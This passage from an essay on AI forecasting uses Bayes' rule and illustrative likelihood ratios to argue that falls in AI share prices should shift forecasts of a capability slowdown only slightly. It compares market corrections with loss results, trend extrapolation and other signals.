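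Five completed episodes are also very few. If 30% of large falls in AI shares were followed by a slowdown in the models, five in a row without one would happen about 17% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the five cases rule out only rates above 45%. Even this is too strong, because the episodes aren't independent. They involve many of the same companies in one boom, and the months after one fall overlap with the months after the next.

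Even a larger sample from the same period couldn't show whether AI shares would fall before a real slowdown, because the capabilities of frontier models never clearly stalled between January 2025 and November 2026. The episodes can only show that shares sometimes fall without a slowdown.

The DeepSeek fall is still enough to disprove the claim that AI shares fall sharply only when the models are disappointing. To find out how often investors give a useful warning, a researcher would have to list technologies that stalled and technologies that kept improving, without looking at their makers' shares. The researcher would then check whether shares in the first group had fallen further than those in the second before the difference between the technologies became public.

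## How far a price fall should change a forecast

AI shares have fallen on good news about models as well as on doubts about profits, so a fall should usually change a forecast of AI progress only a little. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in response to evidence, lets a forecaster work out how much. The forecaster estimates how probable the fall was if a slowdown in the models is coming, and divides this by how probable it was if no slowdown is coming. The result is the likelihood ratio, and

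new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, however dramatic it is.

### An illustrative calculation

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that capability growth will more than halve within two years, which on the ECI means dropping from about 15 points a year to less than 7.5. AI shares then fall sharply. The forecaster thinks such a fall has a 40% chance of happening if a slowdown is coming and a 25% chance if not, so the likelihood ratio is 1.6. Multiplying the initial odds of a slowdown, 0.25, by 1.6 gives 0.40, which raises the chance of a slowdown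 from 20% to about 29%.

Next, a developer trains a larger model, and its loss matches the prediction from experiments on small models. The forecaster gives this result a probability of 0.9 if progress will continue and 0.3 if a slowdown is coming. The 0.3 allows for a slowdown that starts elsewhere, for example in reinforcement learning or funding, while pretraining keeps improving as predicted. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, which by itself would lower the chance of a slowdown from 20% to about 8%. With both pieces of evidence, the odds are 0.25 × 1.6 × 1/3, or 0.13, and the chance is about 12%. If the model had missed its predicted loss, the ratio would have been 0.7/0.1, or 7, and that result alone would have raised the chance from 20% to 64%.

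Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the fall and the loss result are separate pieces of evidence. If shares fell because investors had heard about a bad training run, the forecaster would be counting the same news twice.

A period without a price fall is also evidence. With these numbers, the chance of no fall is 0.60 if a slowdown is coming and 0.75 if not, so seeing no fall should lower the estimated chance of a slowdown from 20% to 17%. A forecaster who adjusts the estimate only after falls will become too pessimistic over time.

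The table keeps the probability of a fall at 0.40 if a slowdown is coming, and varies the probability if it is not.

| Probability of the fall without a slowdown | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a slowdown after the fall | After the fall and the good loss result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 29% | 12% |
| 0.10 | 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 8 | 67% | 40% |

The price fall outweighs the loss result only if its ratio is above 3. Here, that means such falls happen less than about 13% of the time when no slowdown is coming.

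The market fall can also outweigh the loss result if the loss result is weak evidence. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI improved steeply in 2026 because, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, it solved the problem around March and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw treats this ordinary explanation as the default but doesn't claim it is certain. A company can use up a backlog only once, so on this account good losses in 2026 are quite likely even if a slowdown will follow. If the forecaster therefore raises the probability of good losses given a coming slowdown from 0.3 to 0.6, the loss result lowers the probability of a slowdown only from 20% to 14%, and the market fall raises it back to 21%.

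### How often such falls happen anyway

The table shows that the most important number for judging a market fall is how often similar falls happen when the models are doing well. The Nasdaq 100 has had many such falls. Its third correction of 2026 (a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak) began at the end of October. Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Hits Third Correction of 2026 on Unwinding Tech Stock Bets* (2026) links the first two to the outbreak of the Iran war and a summer sell-off in chip shares, and the third to disappointing company results. MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026) gives the same count. The index also had a correction in spring 2025, during the trade war that caused an S&P 500 correction in March of that year, according to WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026).

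That makes four corrections in 23 months. If they came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any two years would be about 98%. Even if a slowdown always brought a correction, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. A forecaster looking two years ahead should therefore learn almost nothing from a Nasdaq 100 correction alone. Over a single quarter, the chance is about 41%, so the ratio could reach about 2.5, but only if a slowdown was certain to cause a correction in that quarter.

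A longer record makes corrections look rarer. In CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026), Chris Larkin of the broker E*TRADE counts 15 corrections from all-time highs since 1983, about one every three years. At that rate, the chance of one in any quarter is only about 8%. But his figure seems to be for the American market as a whole, over four decades that were mostly calmer than 2026. A forecaster who applied it to the Nasdaq 100 in 2026 would read far too much into an ordinary correction.

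Larkin adds that only five of the 15 became bear markets, falls of 20% or more. Waiting for a deeper fall or a worse week wouldn't necessarily give forecasters better evidence, because rarity alone doesn't make an event informative. If a week as bad as the one that ended on 20 November has a 3% chance in a year when a slowdown is coming and a 2% chance in other years, the ratio of the two chances is only 1.5.

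### Other causes and repeated observations

A known cause of the fall lowers the ratio further. Suppose a chief executive's resignation had a 90% chance of causing the fall by itself, and other causes would still produce it with the original probabilities of 0.40 if a slowdown is coming and 0.25 if not. The probability of the fall is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.94, if a slowdown is coming and 1 − 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.925, if not, so the ratio is 1.02. If the resignation had only a 50% chance of causing the fall, the ratio would be 1.12, which would raise a 20% forecast of a slowdown to 22%. Both calculations assume that the resignation was equally likely whether or not a slowdown was coming.

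Sometimes the known cause of a price fall even suggests that more compute will be available. NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Cracks Over 10% From Peak, Enters Correction Phase* attributes part of the July correction to China's announcement that it had begun building immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. The announcement threatened the Dutch company ASML's near-monopoly on these machines, and chip shares fell. But if more companies can make the machines, the world should eventually have more chips to train models on.

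Many shares usually fall together. On 20 November, Nvidia, Micron, AMD and Broadcom each lost between 12% and 14%, while Corning lost about 11% and the energy company Bloom Energy 15%. These six falls were mostly one observation, because investors were selling everything connected to AI. If the shares have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, six equal falls count as about 1.2 independent ones. With a likelihood ratio of 1.6 for each independent fall, a 20% chance of a slowdown would then rise to 31%, whereas treating all six as independent would raise it to 81%. The S&P 500's seven consecutive days of losses and the falls of more than 5% in Japan and South Korea are not fully independent observations either.

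Good news about models also comes in clusters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that forecasters can be more confident when independent trends agree, such as growth in compute, benchmark scores and time horizons. But these trends share many of the same models and some of the same tests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found that repeated observations depend heavily on a few sources. dprkay gives a small example from METR's study of Anthropic. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and are probably other versions of the same pretrained models.

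### Price rises

Rises in share prices deserve the same discount as falls. Oracle's shares rose 36% in one day in September 2025 after the company announced a deal with OpenAI, but had lost nearly all of that gain by early November, according to *Nasdaq set for worst week since April as AI nerves flare* (Towfighi, 2025). AI's prospects had not risen and fallen by that much. In December, Oracle fell nearly 11% and Broadcom 11.4% after both reported higher profits than analysts had expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tumbling tech stocks drag Wall Street to its worst day* (2025). Broadcom's AI chip revenue had grown by 74%, but its shares had already risen by 75% that year. Share prices depend on how news compares with expectations, so they can fall on excellent news if investors expected even better.

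Other causes are just as common when share prices rise. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its training delay made headlines, but the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* concludes that nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the announcement.

A forecaster who counts price falls as evidence of a slowdown but ignores rises as evidence against one makes a large error. Giving each of the three corrections of 2026 a likelihood ratio of 1.6 would raise a 20% chance of a slowdown to 51%. Yet the Nasdaq 100 had risen between the corrections, and it was still up 11% for the year when the third was confirmed at the close on 2 November, as Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026) notes. The Nasdaq Composite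 had also gained more than 50% between April and early November 2025, according to Valetkevitch's *Stocks extend recent fall on AI rally fears, US yields dip*.

### Continued trends as a starting point

The calculation also needs a starting estimate, and the 20% was invented. One way to choose it is to look at how often steady trends in technology have broken. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested cost forecasts for 53 technologies. They forecast costs from past dates using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They found that trends do break, but not so often or so badly that forecasting is useless.

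Price trends differ enormously between technologies. Adjusted for inflation, the price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a lasting trend, nuclear electricity has become two or three times as expensive, and the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. It is useful to assume that each technology's price will keep changing at its own past rate. In at least one case, experts did worse than this assumption would have, underestimating American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for decades.

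Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. The best forecast therefore starts from the latest value instead of returning to the old line. The typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m comes from errors in the estimated trend, which matter more the further ahead one looks.

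The same formula applies to the ECI, which already rises roughly in a straight line. The table uses an assumed trend of 15 points a year and a guessed yearly shock of 5 points.

| Years ahead | Expected gain | Typical error with 3 years of data | With 15 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 30 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 75 | 18.3 | 12.9 |

The expected gain over two years is 30 points, so a gain of less than half that would fall short by more than 15 points, or 1.6 typical errors. The chance of that is about 5% if we know the size of the shocks, and about 12% if we have to estimate it from three yearly changes. The 20% in the example is more cautious than the trend alone would suggest.

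Some extra caution is justified because Farmer and Lafond studied costs rather than abilities, and technologies that failed early may have left no price records to study. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law, which extrapolates from time, with Wright's law, which extrapolates from cumulative production. Their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so agreement between the two methods offers only limited reassurance that a forecast is right.

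Short-range extrapolation has worked well for AI so far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and extrapolates to a score of 4.4 by October 2028. On the ECI, extending a trend of 15 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 gives about 166 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. This only partly tests the extrapolation, because Epoch AI estimated the trend from data that ran to December 2025, after GPT-5's release.

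Individual forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher explains why a forecast for the end of 2026 already looked too low in February. Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks, each estimated to take a person more than eight hours, though it solved only four reliably. The researcher no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

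A trend can look steady shortly before it slows sharply. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes an alternative to the usual exponential account, and such alternatives are hard to rule out with a short record. In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate is 90% of its original value when the quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% when it has reached half. Going from a tenth to half takes a little over three of the original doubling times. If time horizons followed such a curve and originally doubled every four months, their growth rate would fall from 90% to 50% of its original value in about a year.

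### Short forecasts and long forecasts

A market fall can cause a slowdown as well as signal one, because it can make data centres harder to finance. The effect would take time, because developers will train most of next year's models on chips that companies have already bought or ordered. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects a similar lag between a chip's announcement and its widespread use. Nvidia announced its Rubin Ultra system for 2027, but he expects companies to finish only a fraction of the installations in 2028 and most in 2029.

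Suppose a fall lasting several quarters raises the chance of a deep spending cut from 10% to 40%. Suppose also that the chance of a slowdown over three years is 50% with such a cut and 20% without it. The overall chance of a slowdown then rises from 23% to 32%. Over one year, a cut has little time to affect the models, so suppose the chances are 12% with a cut and 10% without. The overall chance then rises only from 10.2% to 10.8%. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show why the same fall can justify a noticeable change in a forecast for 2029 and almost none in a forecast for 2027.

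A price fall that reverses within weeks should not change the short-term or long-term forecast much, since managers are unlikely to have revised their plans. A new result on model loss or a successful test of an unreleased model is far more useful for the short-term forecast than a price fall.

### Which signals to watch

The table ranks some signals by how well they should distinguish slowing progress from continuing progress. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody has a record of past slowdowns in frontier AI to test it against.

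| Signal | Possible sign of a slowdown | Other possible explanation | Most useful for forecasts of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against disclosed compute | Loss well above the prediction made before training | A fault in the training run | Up to a year |
| ECI slope over several quarters | Growth at half the old rate | Delayed releases or unsuitable benchmarks | One to two years |
| Spending guidance | Several large buyers cut next year's plans | Cheaper chips or better methods | Two to three years |
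| Chip orders | Buyers cancel or postpone orders | Earlier over-ordering or a change of supplier | Two to three years |
| Credit spreads | Wider spreads for several quarters | Heavy borrowing or general fear | Two to four years |
| Weekly share prices | A sharp fall | Almost anything that affects profits, interest rates or nerves | Hardly any, unless the fall lasts |

Loss against compute comes first because a miss would be hard to explain if the developer had made its prediction in advance and the run had no faults. However, outsiders can't see this signal. OpenAI and Anthropic have published losses against dates rather than compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures, discusses what further data would help. The audit of forecasting evidence also found that records rarely connect a system's compute to its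 capabilities.

Pretraining loss can mislead a forecaster who doesn't also track compute. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but on Anthropic's AECI they scored 127, 142.5 and 149, according to IT之家. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. A forecaster who watched loss alone would have expected a slowdown just as reinforcement learning was making the models much better. Forecasters therefore also need the ECI slope, although it shows a change only after the models exist.

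Detecting a change in the index's slope takes several quarters of data. At 15 points a year the index gains 3.75 points in a quarter, and at half that rate it gains 1.9. If each best score has a typical error of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has an error of about 2.1, which is larger than the 1.9-point gap between the two rates. After four quarters the gap is 7.5 points, and the slowdown would be clear. Some of the curves that Epoch AI used to look for acceleration, such as its quadratic, can't bend downwards, so a test for a slowdown would need different curves. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, would watch Anthropic's index most closely, because it probably contains more programming and other multi-step work, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top.

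Spending guidance ranks above chip orders because the buyers publish it every quarter and it covers buildings and power as well as chips. Outsiders see chip orders mostly through suppliers' revenue. Lenders can lose money if a company fails but don't share in its gains if it succeeds, so credit spreads respond less than share prices to changes in expected distant profits. Spreads still reflect the risk that lenders won't be repaid, which can rise while AI models improve.

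### What investors may know

The example already allows for the possibility that a fall could reflect private knowledge, such as a failed training run that outsiders will hear about months later. Suppose the probability of a fall is 0.90 if informed investors sell and 0.25 otherwise. The example's 0.40 probability of a fall if a slowdown is coming then implies that informed investors would know about the slowdown and sell a little under a quarter of the time.

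If investors always knew about a slowdown, the likelihood ratio would be 0.90/0.25, or 3.6, and the fall would raise a 20% chance of a slowdown to 47%. The good loss result would then bring it back down to 23%. Even with perfectly informed investors, a fall in the whole market would not be clear evidence of a slowdown, because the market often falls for other reasons. As with the Challenger contractors, investors' knowledge would be easier to detect in one supplier's shares.

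### What developers may want to report

Developers have an interest in reporting good results, and this can weaken the evidence from their reports as much as a market fall strengthens the case for a slowdown. Suppose developers present a missed prediction as a success 40% of the time. The probability of a reported success is then 0.58 if a slowdown is coming and 0.94 if not. A reported success lowers the chance of a slowdown from 20% to 13%, instead of to 8%, and the market fall in the example raises it back to 20%.

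Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving more weight to results that are hard to fake or that others can check. Anyone can inspect a machine-checked proof if the developer releases it, and Microsoft could score its own model on OpenAI's test text. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to pretraining a new frontier model, according to Tech Trenches. The legal risk makes the delay more believable, though outsiders still can't verify the dates.

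A company's silence is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz wrote in TheZvi that securities law might prevent Anthropic from publishing its losses until 14 December, when the restrictions that follow a share listing would end. Anthropic published them on 4 December, but its silence in November may still have been a legal precaution, so a forecaster could not safely take it as a sign of bad results.
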